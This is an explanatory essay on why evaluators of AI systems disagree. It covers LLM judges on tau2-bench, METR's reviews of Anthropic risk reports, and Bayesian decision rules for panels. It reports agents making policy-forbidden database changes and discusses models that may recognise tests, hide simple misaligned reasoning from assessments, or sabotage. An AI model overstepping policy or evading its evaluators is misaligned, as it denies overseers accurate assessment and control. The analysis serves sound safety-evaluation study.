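Evaluations of the same events can also measure different things. In the preprint *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (November 2026) scored 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. The benchmark's scoring compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct result. Companies that use such agents have no list of correct results, so they often ask another language model to read the conversation and return "pass" or "fail".

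When Im ran this AI judge twice on the same episodes, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. For comparison, two scorers who each passed half the episodes at random would agree 50% of the time.

The first figure concerns reliability, which is how consistently a measure gives the same result under the same conditions. The second bears on construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable, but a second weighing will not reveal the error. For the same reason, a second verdict from the AI judge adds hardly any new evidence, much like a report from the assessor who always copies Karl.

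One of Im's examples shows why the two methods disagree. The agent cancels a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy forbids it, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passes the episode because the conversation went well, while the benchmark fails it because the database is wrong.

To see which failures each method missed, two people independently labelled 120 episodes. They recorded whether the agent had completed the task, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. They found 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change:

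| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| AI judge, with or without the policy document | 10 or 11 |
| Judge using a stronger model | 6 |
| Judge using a stronger model, with the policy document | 0, but it also failed most of the episodes that were correct |
| Simple rule comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred | 0 |

The judge's sensitivity to forbidden changes was therefore at most 1 in 11. The probability of a pass was at least 10/11 when there was a forbidden change and at most 1 when there was not, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.91 for a forbidden change. Without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes. Even if the judge passed every episode without a forbidden change, a pass would lower the probability of a forbidden change only from 11.1% to 10.2%. These figures are uncertain because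 they rest on 11 cases, but the judge's approval was clearly poor evidence that the agent had followed the rules.

The simple rule did well because it used part of the benchmark's answer key, which records whether the agent should change anything in each task. A company would not have this information for a new customer's request. The benchmark's scoring is also incomplete. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to the data broke the policy even though the final database was correct. Someone who knows only that the judge and the benchmark agree 56.2% of the time can't tell which is right, or whether "right" means completing the task or obeying the rules.

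### Psychiatrists with different standards

Im's judge was consistent but often missed the failure that mattered. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found a different problem, poor agreement among experts. Three psychiatrists with similar training used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where agreement might seem most important.

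Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, whereas random mistakes would have scattered the ratings in both directions. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach to the work. One put safety first, one put keeping the person engaged first, and one paid particular attention to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different standards, and they call averages of such ratings "arithmetic compromises".

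Suppose a chatbot tells a distressed user to call a crisis line and then ends the conversation. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might rate the reply 5 out of 5, and one who cares most about engagement might rate it 1. The average is 3, the same as for a bland reply that both rate 3. A developer who trained a chatbot on the averages would teach it that the two replies were equally good, although neither psychiatrist thinks so.

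This interpretation is plausible but uncertain. The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't separate the effect of the approach from the psychiatrist's own habits. People may also explain their ratings afterwards by principles that didn't guide them. Asking several psychiatrists to describe their approach before they rate anything would be a better test.

### When averaging is a mistake

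Averaging two results makes sense when both estimate the same quantity and their errors tend to cancel, as with the two thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees. An evaluator can check this by asking whether the results would converge if each study were repeated many times. Readings from two sound thermometers would, but a larger version of Zhang's study would still measure accuracy on a computer, and running the AI judge a hundred times would still measure how the conversation reads. With more psychiatrists, the average rating would stabilize, but its value would depend on how many of each kind the developer had recruited.

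Two evaluations can keep giving different results even when they measure the same thing. One thermometer may read four degrees too high, and recalibrating it is then better than averaging the two readings. The evaluator therefore still has to check what each evaluation measures.

The two biology studies measure different things, accuracy on a computer and success in a laboratory. The geometric mean of their results, 4.16 and 0.79, is about 1.8, which measures neither. Pooling rules do not help because they combine credences in a single claim. Someone who wants to know about laboratory success should choose a claim about it and treat the computer study as indirect evidence about that claim.

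Suppose Ruth gives equal credence to two possibilities, that models have no effect on laboratory success and that they multiply it by 1.4. She thinks a large gain on computer tasks has probability 0.95 if models help in the laboratory and 0.8 if they do not, because a model can supply a lot of knowledge without helping much with laboratory work. Zhang's result, the most striking number in either study, therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.19 and raises her credence that models help from 50% to 54%. Hong's result, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 to 1 in the other direction, then lowers it to 46%. If Karl thinks Zhang's result should count for more, he and Ruth can discuss whether 0.8 is too high.

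## When a developer and an outside reviewer read the same evidence

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes reports on how much risk those models pose. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of these reports since October 2025. In four of the reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but disputed something else, such as the value of a test. Both organizations mostly express the risk in words such as "very low", so the probabilities below for Ruth and Karl are illustrations, not estimates by either organization.

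### Agreement on sabotage, disagreement on a test

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage from its summer 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by an AI model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The reviewers read drafts with and without redactions and obtained further nonpublic evidence by following up on Anthropic's arguments. They agreed that the risk was low and found the evidence reasonably complete.

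Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic claimed that the model could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this left out simple reasoning, for instance about misaligned goals or whether the model was being tested. Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of such "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's evaluations making it obvious. METR still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so its confidence fell only slightly. In Bayesian terms, METR gave the clean evaluations less weight than Anthropic did and relied more on its prior, which gives less reassurance about a more capable model.

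In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time the main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for harmful tendencies in the model. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognize when it was being tested, like the system in the earlier example, and that this could weaken the results. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

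Those misses are valuable evidence, because sensitivity is hard to measure without a confirmed case of severe misalignment to test on. They are not conclusive, since an assessment that overlooks mild misbehaviour might still catch the severe kind.

Besides Anthropic's assessment, METR (2026) used its own measurement of the length of task Opus 4.6 could complete and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations. It was also more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

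Two assessors, Ruth and Karl, might nearly agree about a model while disagreeing about the test. Both start with a 2% credence that the model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and both think a harmless model has a 95% chance of passing. Ruth thinks the test catches 90% of dangerous models, while Karl thinks it catches 40%. The model passes. Ruth writes her report before the model is released. Karl writes his some weeks after the release, which has been uneventful. He thinks an uneventful release is five times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous.

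| Illustrative credence that the model is dangerous | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assessment | 2% | 2% |
| After the model passes | 0.21% | 1.3% |
| After weeks of public use without incident | Not yet available | 0.26% |
| A later, more capable model: before the assessment | 10% | 10% |
| The later model: after it passes, before release | 1.2% | 6.6% |

Their final figures for the first model are 0.21% and 0.26%, so either could accept the other's conclusion. The disagreement matters when the developer has to decide whether to release the next model, because that model has no record of public use yet and Karl's credence is more than five times Ruth's. So METR, in agreeing about Opus 4.6, did not endorse using the assessment to clear later models.

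Verbal labels can also hide a difference between estimates. If Ruth later took the uneventful release into account as Karl did, her estimate would fall to 0.04%, a sixth of his, and both might still call the risk "very low". In October 2025 METR wrote that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "low", although Anthropic had called it "very low but not negligible". The same difference in wording marked an increase in August 2026, when Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

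### A conclusion that needed other evidence

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 also concluded that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence to rely on.

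Most of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and all 15 say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 18% of all employees may still think it could. If one of the 15 had instead given no answer but would have said yes, that limit would rise to 28%.

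METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluation results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It reached the same posterior as Anthropic from different evidence, which is coherent because a person can give the survey a likelihood ratio close to 1 and still be confident for other reasons. But someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would give the survey more weight than METR did.

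METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it, and this too could be dangerous. Better survey data would not answer this objection, because it is about which claim to assess. In August Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research, and by November the speed of research was the main point at issue.

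### Reviewing an argument without the data

Anthropic's next report covered its models up to 15 July 2026. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one step in the case on misalignment is the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four arguments for this, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

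Whether four such arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose each divides the odds by 3, starting from even odds. Four independent arguments bring the probability down to 1.2%. If two share a weakness and together count as only one, the probability is 3.6%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could be such a weakness. If earlier models did so too, the good experience with them and the clean assessment of the current ones could be misleading for the same reason.

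The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A favourable review would be weak evidence, because a misaligned model would also have a motive to write one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers in this position can examine how the arguments fit together, but they must take the test results on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues write that they made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

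A developer's veto over critical reviews need not change how much weight an outside reader should give a published reassuring review. Suppose Ruth thinks a reviewer would write a reassuring review with probability 0.8 if a system is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. A reassuring review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38, for danger. If the developer blocks half of all critical reviews, a published reassuring review still has the same ratio, because the developer would have let it through whether the system is safe or dangerous.

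The veto changes what Ruth should infer when no review appears. The developer would suppress a review in 35% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. If Ruth knows that someone commissioned a review that never came out, its absence multiplies her odds of danger by 3.5, just as a critical review would have. If she doesn't know, she loses that information. Developers could prevent this by announcing every review when they commission it.

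A veto does more harm if reviewers soften their drafts to avoid it. If they turned half their critical reviews into reassuring ones, a reassuring review would have a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.9, or 0.72, and Ruth would learn much less from it. The statement by Jurkovic and colleagues rules out such changes after Anthropic saw the draft, but it can't show whether the veto influenced the draft itself. METR's blunt review in May is some evidence that its staff do not write to please Anthropic.

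### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI-assisted research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

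Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public wording with the private version of the report that METR read. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

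METR in November and Anthropic in private both called a factor above 2 "plausible". They differed more over what the public should have been told in August. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

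A threshold can make a small difference in estimates look like a contradiction. Suppose Ruth's best estimate of the factor is 1.9 and Karl's is 2.1. Each is 90% sure that the true value is between two thirds and one and a half times their own estimate, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Ruth then gives a 42% chance that the factor is above 2, and Karl gives 58%. If someone asks them for a yes or no on whether it is above 2, Ruth says no and Karl says yes.

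The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the baseline. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on the same day as its review, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

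These comparisons can give different answers from the same data. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period. If AI accounted for a sixth of the earlier pace, the present pace without any AI would be about 1.03, and the factor would be about 1.9. Two assessors could therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether Anthropic had reached a factor of 2.

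METR's estimate of the increase is uncertain. It rests partly on a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look larger than it was.

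On 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One day earlier, in the technical documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

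Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. METR's claim was about the July models, so the filing does not confirm it. Citing the filing as proof that METR was right would confuse two different readings of the threshold.

### Differences within each organization

METR's "twice as fast" estimate was the judgment of most, but not all, of the team that did the work. The team said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani also report disagreements within METR in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who describes the project as her colleagues' work, wrote that from her reading the threshold "has already been crossed", which is firmer than METR's "plausible". Anthropic's staff also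 had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. The disagreement between the two organizations may well be smaller than the disagreements within them, and readers could judge this better if each published the spread of its members' estimates.

The evidence seems to have changed METR's views. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also writes that its view of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, changed several times as it received more detailed information. It eventually found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this.

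METR was also sceptical of surveys regardless of which conclusion they supported. In May it had discounted a staff survey that suggested low risk. In the autumn, Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, even though they supported the conclusion that AI was speeding up research. The participants in the death penalty experiment, by contrast, were more critical of whichever study contradicted their opinion.

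### What redaction leaves for the reader

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Outside readers therefore get METR's opinion in place of much of the data, and have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

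A reviewer could make up for some of this by publishing its credences from before and after the work. Suppose METR's credence that Anthropic's pace had doubled rose from 20% to 60%. Its odds would have risen from 1/4 to 3/2, a factor of 6. If the published benchmarks accounted for a factor of 2, the hidden evidence must have accounted for the remaining factor of 3. Ruth, starting at 10%, would reach 18% on the benchmarks alone and 40% if she also accepted METR's reading of the hidden evidence.

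Even then, she would be relying on a single reading of the evidence. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. Another expert might have given the same evidence a factor of 1 or 5. Anthropic might also object to publishing the credences, since its redactions already limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

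Redaction can bias the remaining evidence, but readers may not know in which direction. Thezvi infers that METR's full case is stronger than the public one. This is plausible because Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster, and such information would often show what was working. But a company might equally want to hide what was slowing it down, and thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

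METR can work with AI companies without heavy redaction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. However, that study concerned the risk of AI agents going rogue, not the methods that make one company's research faster than another's.

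### Why agreement is not a second witness

A reader who updates on Anthropic's conclusion and then again on METR's agreement will count much of the same evidence twice, as Ruth would if she treated Karl's reading of a shared test as a new test. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence for METR's November assessment. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. In 2025, Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions because of their exchanges.

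Elga distinguishes information from judgment, and in November METR contributed mostly judgment. It neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so if Anthropic's benchmark scores were wrong, METR's estimate would probably be wrong too. In March and May, METR also had results from its own tests, which made its agreement more informative.

Incentives could affect METR's judgment as well. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. If that dependence made METR lenient, its reassurances would be weaker evidence, but its criticisms would be stronger evidence because METR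 would have made them against its own interest.

Others might suspect the opposite bias. Mother Jones describes the field of AI safety as a small world of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks. A reader who expects alarm from such groups will learn little from METR's report of acceleration, but more from its agreement that the risk was low. Readers should decide which bias they think is more likely before giving METR's verdicts extra weight in either direction.

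### The reasons for the terms

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day METR's assessment came out. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons. He also promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position under its scaling policy.

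METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and said the public now had to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal. In 2025 it had found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. METR has a reason to accept restrictive terms, since it would otherwise see none of this evidence. Anthropic gave it more than it had expected, including about 15 interviews with key staff, but withheld a few items as too sensitive. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said the published report "is missing too much". Cotra, who finds the acceleration alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence.

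Anthropic has since offered six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. This could let them look for evidence that Anthropic had not thought to provide, or had preferred not to. But the access depends on company policy, and Mother Jones contrasts it with the much stricter standards of independence for bank examiners.

McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it does not apply to every reader. Thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Another option is to give a second group of evaluators the unredacted evidence in confidence, without telling them what METR had concluded. If they also arrived at a factor of about 2, the public would have less reason to worry that the figure depended on METR's judgment. The second group would still be relying on Anthropic's data, so it would need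 to run some tests of its own to check the data.

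## From different credences to one decision

A regulator may have to release a system or hold it back while her assessors disagree about how likely it is to be dangerous. Their disagreement matters to her decision only if their credences fall on opposite sides of the probability above which holding the system back is the better choice.

### The action threshold

Let *h* be the cost of holding back a safe system and *r* the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and suppose that the other two outcomes cost nothing. Someone whose credence in danger is *p* expects to lose *p* × *r* by releasing the system and (1 − *p*) × *h* by holding it back. Holding it back is therefore better when *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which rearranges to:

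*p* > *h* / (*h* + *r*)

The regulator has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but not how bad either is in absolute terms. Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) makes the same point about any choice between two actions.

In the earlier example of a system that might recognise its test, one clean result left Ruth at 3.7% and Karl at 10.8%. What they should do depends on the ratio of *h* to *r*:

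| Cost of holding back a safe system to cost of releasing a dangerous one | Threshold | Ruth (3.7%) | Karl (10.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 2.0% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1 to 19 | 5% | Release | Hold back |
| 1 to 5 | 16.7% | Release | Release |

If the two experts agree on how bad each mistake would be, they make different decisions only when releasing a dangerous system is between about 8 and 26 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Experts can also make opposite choices when their credences match. This happened when both put the probability that the system was dangerous at 2.7%, but one judged releasing a dangerous system to be 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one and the other judged it 100 times as bad.

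### What it is worth to settle the crux

If the ratio is 1 to 19, Ruth would release the system and Karl would not. They would agree if they knew whether the system can recognise the test, because both would hold it back if it can (at 11.7%) and release it if it can't (at 2.7%).

The value of information is the amount by which a person expects it to reduce her losses. We measure Ruth's losses in units of the loss from holding back a safe system. If she releases the system now, she expects to lose 3.68% × 19, or 0.70. Having seen the clean result, she thinks there is a 10.9% chance that the system can recognise the test. If she learned that it could, she would hold it back and expect to lose 0.88, rather than 2.21 from releasing it. If she learned that it could not, she would release it as planned and save nothing. Learning the answer would therefore reduce her expected loss by 10.9% × (2.21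 − 0.88), or about 0.145. She should investigate if settling the question would lose her less than about a seventh of what she would lose by holding back a safe system.

Running the original test again would be worth slightly more to her than settling the crux. She thinks there is a 21% chance that a second run would find a problem, which would raise her credence to 9.4% and lead her to hold the system back. If its errors are independent of the first run's, the second run is worth about 0.185 to her. If there were more than a 22% chance that it would simply reproduce the first result, settling the crux would be worth more. For Karl, the two options are worth almost the same, 0.042 for settling the crux and 0.040 for the second run.

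But a second run cannot settle their disagreement:

| What they learn | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| The system can recognise the test | 11.7%, hold back | 11.7%, hold back |
| It cannot recognise the test | 2.7%, release | 2.7%, release |
| A second run finds nothing | 2.1%, release | 12.4%, hold back |
| A second run finds a problem | 9.4%, hold back | 3.9%, release |

If the second run found a problem, they would swap sides, because Karl would take the problem as a sign that the system was not hiding anything. Ruth could reasonably choose the second run if the decision were hers alone. If the decision needs both of them, they should investigate recognition.

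A question can also be a crux for two people's opinions without affecting their decision. At a ratio of 1 to 50, learning whether the system can recognise the test would still bring Ruth and Karl to the same credence. But it would have no value for their decision, because they would hold the system back even at a credence of 2.7%. A search for cruxes like the Forecasting Research Institute's finds questions that would change people's forecasts, but a regulator would still have to check which of those questions could change her decision.

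### Whether scientists should judge the costs

The threshold depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be, and philosophers disagree about whether scientists should make that judgment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't avoid it. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

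Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, and should only report how probable they are. How serious a mistake is depends on what people will do with a hypothesis, which the hypothesis itself does not specify. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. Suppose tests put the chance of this at 1%. A vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys might use the batch if the chance is below 5%, while a doctor who wants to inoculate children might insist on 0.01%. A scientist who simply declares the batch good or bad will therefore mislead one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for those with less at stake. If the scientist reports the 1% chance instead, each can make the right choice.

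Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 1%. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he considered Rudner's argument one of the most serious objections to his view. His answer seems right for credences, since Ruth can report that hers is 3.7% without first accepting the hypothesis that 3.7% is correct. But she must still decide when to stop checking the assumptions behind that figure, and how long she should check depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

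Douglas (2000) raises a more practical problem in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*: scientists take inductive risks long before they report a conclusion. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat livers from this study at least three times, with different results. In 1990, seven pathologists examining them at the paper industry's request could not agree on how to classify some growths and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because livers from the two higher-dose groups also showed signs of poisoning, which could have revealed the dose.

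Interpreting the results carries a similar risk. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, which might mean a low dose is safe. But with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a 1% increase in cancer. Countries that assume there is a safe dose allow about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that do not, such as the United States.

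Jeffrey's approach can deal with part of this. Pathologists could report how many growths were borderline, and the regulator could see how much the result depended on them. But a study involves too many small judgments for anyone to report them all, and Douglas is right that a regulator who receives only the final figure can't reconsider them. She still does not treat values as evidence, because wanting a conclusion to be true is no reason to believe it.

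If assessors do consider the harm that errors would cause, the regulator may count it twice. Suppose she sets her threshold at 5% to allow for the harm a dangerous system would do, and an assessor's credence would be 3% if he treated borderline cases evenly. If he treats them all as signs of danger and reports 6%, she will hold back a system she would have released by her own standard. Assessors who lean one way on borderline cases should therefore tell her so.

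Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by broadening his assumption about how they must report their results. Some forms of report clearly require a value judgment. If a ministry asks whether a risk is "low" or "moderate" and draws the line at 5%, an adviser who can't tell whether her credence is 4% or 6% has to consider which mistake would be worse. Anthropic's early-warning threshold created a similar difficulty because the best estimates were close to it.

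### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose a panel has to make the decision and its members disagree about both the facts and how good or bad each outcome would be. Two requirements seem natural. The panel should choose as a single Bayesian would, with one set of credences and one set of values. And if every member prefers one option to another, the panel should too (the Pareto principle). In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved that, under mild conditions, two Bayesians who differ in both credences and values can meet both requirements only by adopting one person's credences and values completely.

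A compromise can fail when experts disagree about both probabilities and values. Suppose Ruth's credence that a system is dangerous is 1% and Karl's is 20%. Both count a month wasted by holding back a safe system as a loss of 1, but Ruth counts the harm from releasing a dangerous system as 50 and Karl counts it as 3. To respect every preference they share, the panel has to rank options by a weighted average of their expected losses. With equal weights, the harm has an average expected loss of (0.01 × 50 + 0.20 × 3)/2, or 0.55, if it happens only when the system is dangerous. A month wasted in the same circumstances has an average of 0.105, so the panel treats the harm as about 5 times as bad. If both happened only when the system was safe, the panel would treat the harm as about 29 times as bad, because Ruth's values count for more in circumstances she thinks likely, and Karl's in those he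 thinks likely. A Bayesian with one set of values would have to use the same ratio in both cases, and the panel can do so only if it gives all the weight to one member.

The panel might try to avoid this problem by letting the badness of a harm depend on the circumstances. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, a 1991 sequel by the same three researchers, finds that even then, a compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

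Another option is to reject the Pareto principle. With the same numbers, Ruth expects to lose 0.5 if the panel releases the system and 0.99 if it does not. Karl expects to lose 0.6 and 0.8. Both vote for release, Ruth because she thinks danger is very unlikely and Karl because he thinks the harm would be mild. But if the panel averages their credences and their estimates of the harm, it has a 10.5% credence in a harm of 26.5. It then expects to lose 2.8 by releasing the system and 0.9 by holding it back, so it should hold back a system that both members want to release.

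In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He argues that such agreement gives an outside observer no good reason to adopt the preference. He assumes that everyone involved is rational and can defend their preferences, so this is not a criticism of Ruth or Karl. He also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which a unanimous decision is legitimate because the people made it. A minister might therefore respect a board's unanimous vote because the board had the authority to decide, without taking the vote as evidence that the decision was wise.

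*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, so each must be very confident of winning, and they can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that a Bayesian group satisfies this weaker principle exactly when its credences and its values are both linear combinations of its members'. The weaker principle allows the averages that Ruth and Karl's panel used, and the panel may hold the system back.

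Even the weaker principle can require a bad decision. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes the problem of complementary ignorance, in which people agree on a probability only because each has different private information. In the earlier example of a system with mismatched components, Ruth and Karl had each inspected one component, and both put the probability of danger at 50%. If both thought a dangerous release slightly less bad than a needless delay, they would both vote for release. Yet their information together proves that the system is dangerous, so they should share it before they vote.

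Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) suggest a different test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A unanimous preference should count only if some shared belief would justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because no shared belief about who is likely to win would make both men want to fight. Ruth and Karl's vote passes because both would favour release at a credence of 1%. But Karl's credence is 20%, so someone who finds their unanimity spurious will think this test too lenient. A panel can help readers judge for themselves by publishing its members' credences separately from their cost estimates.

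### Acting on a range

A panel that does not want to average its members' credences can report a range, such as 1% to 20%, but someone then has to act on it. If the threshold is outside the range, every credence in the range favours the same action. At a cost ratio of 1 to 19 the threshold is 5%, which is inside, and the panel needs a further rule:

| Rule | Choice at 1 to 19 |
|---|---|
| Choose the option whose highest expected loss is lowest | Hold back (0.99 against 3.8) |
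| Choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest | Hold back (0.8 against 3.0) |
| Allow any option that is best at some credence in the range | Either |
| Keep the status quo unless every credence favours a change | Depends on whether the system is already in use |
| Ignore probabilities and avoid the worst outcome | Hold back (1 against 19) |

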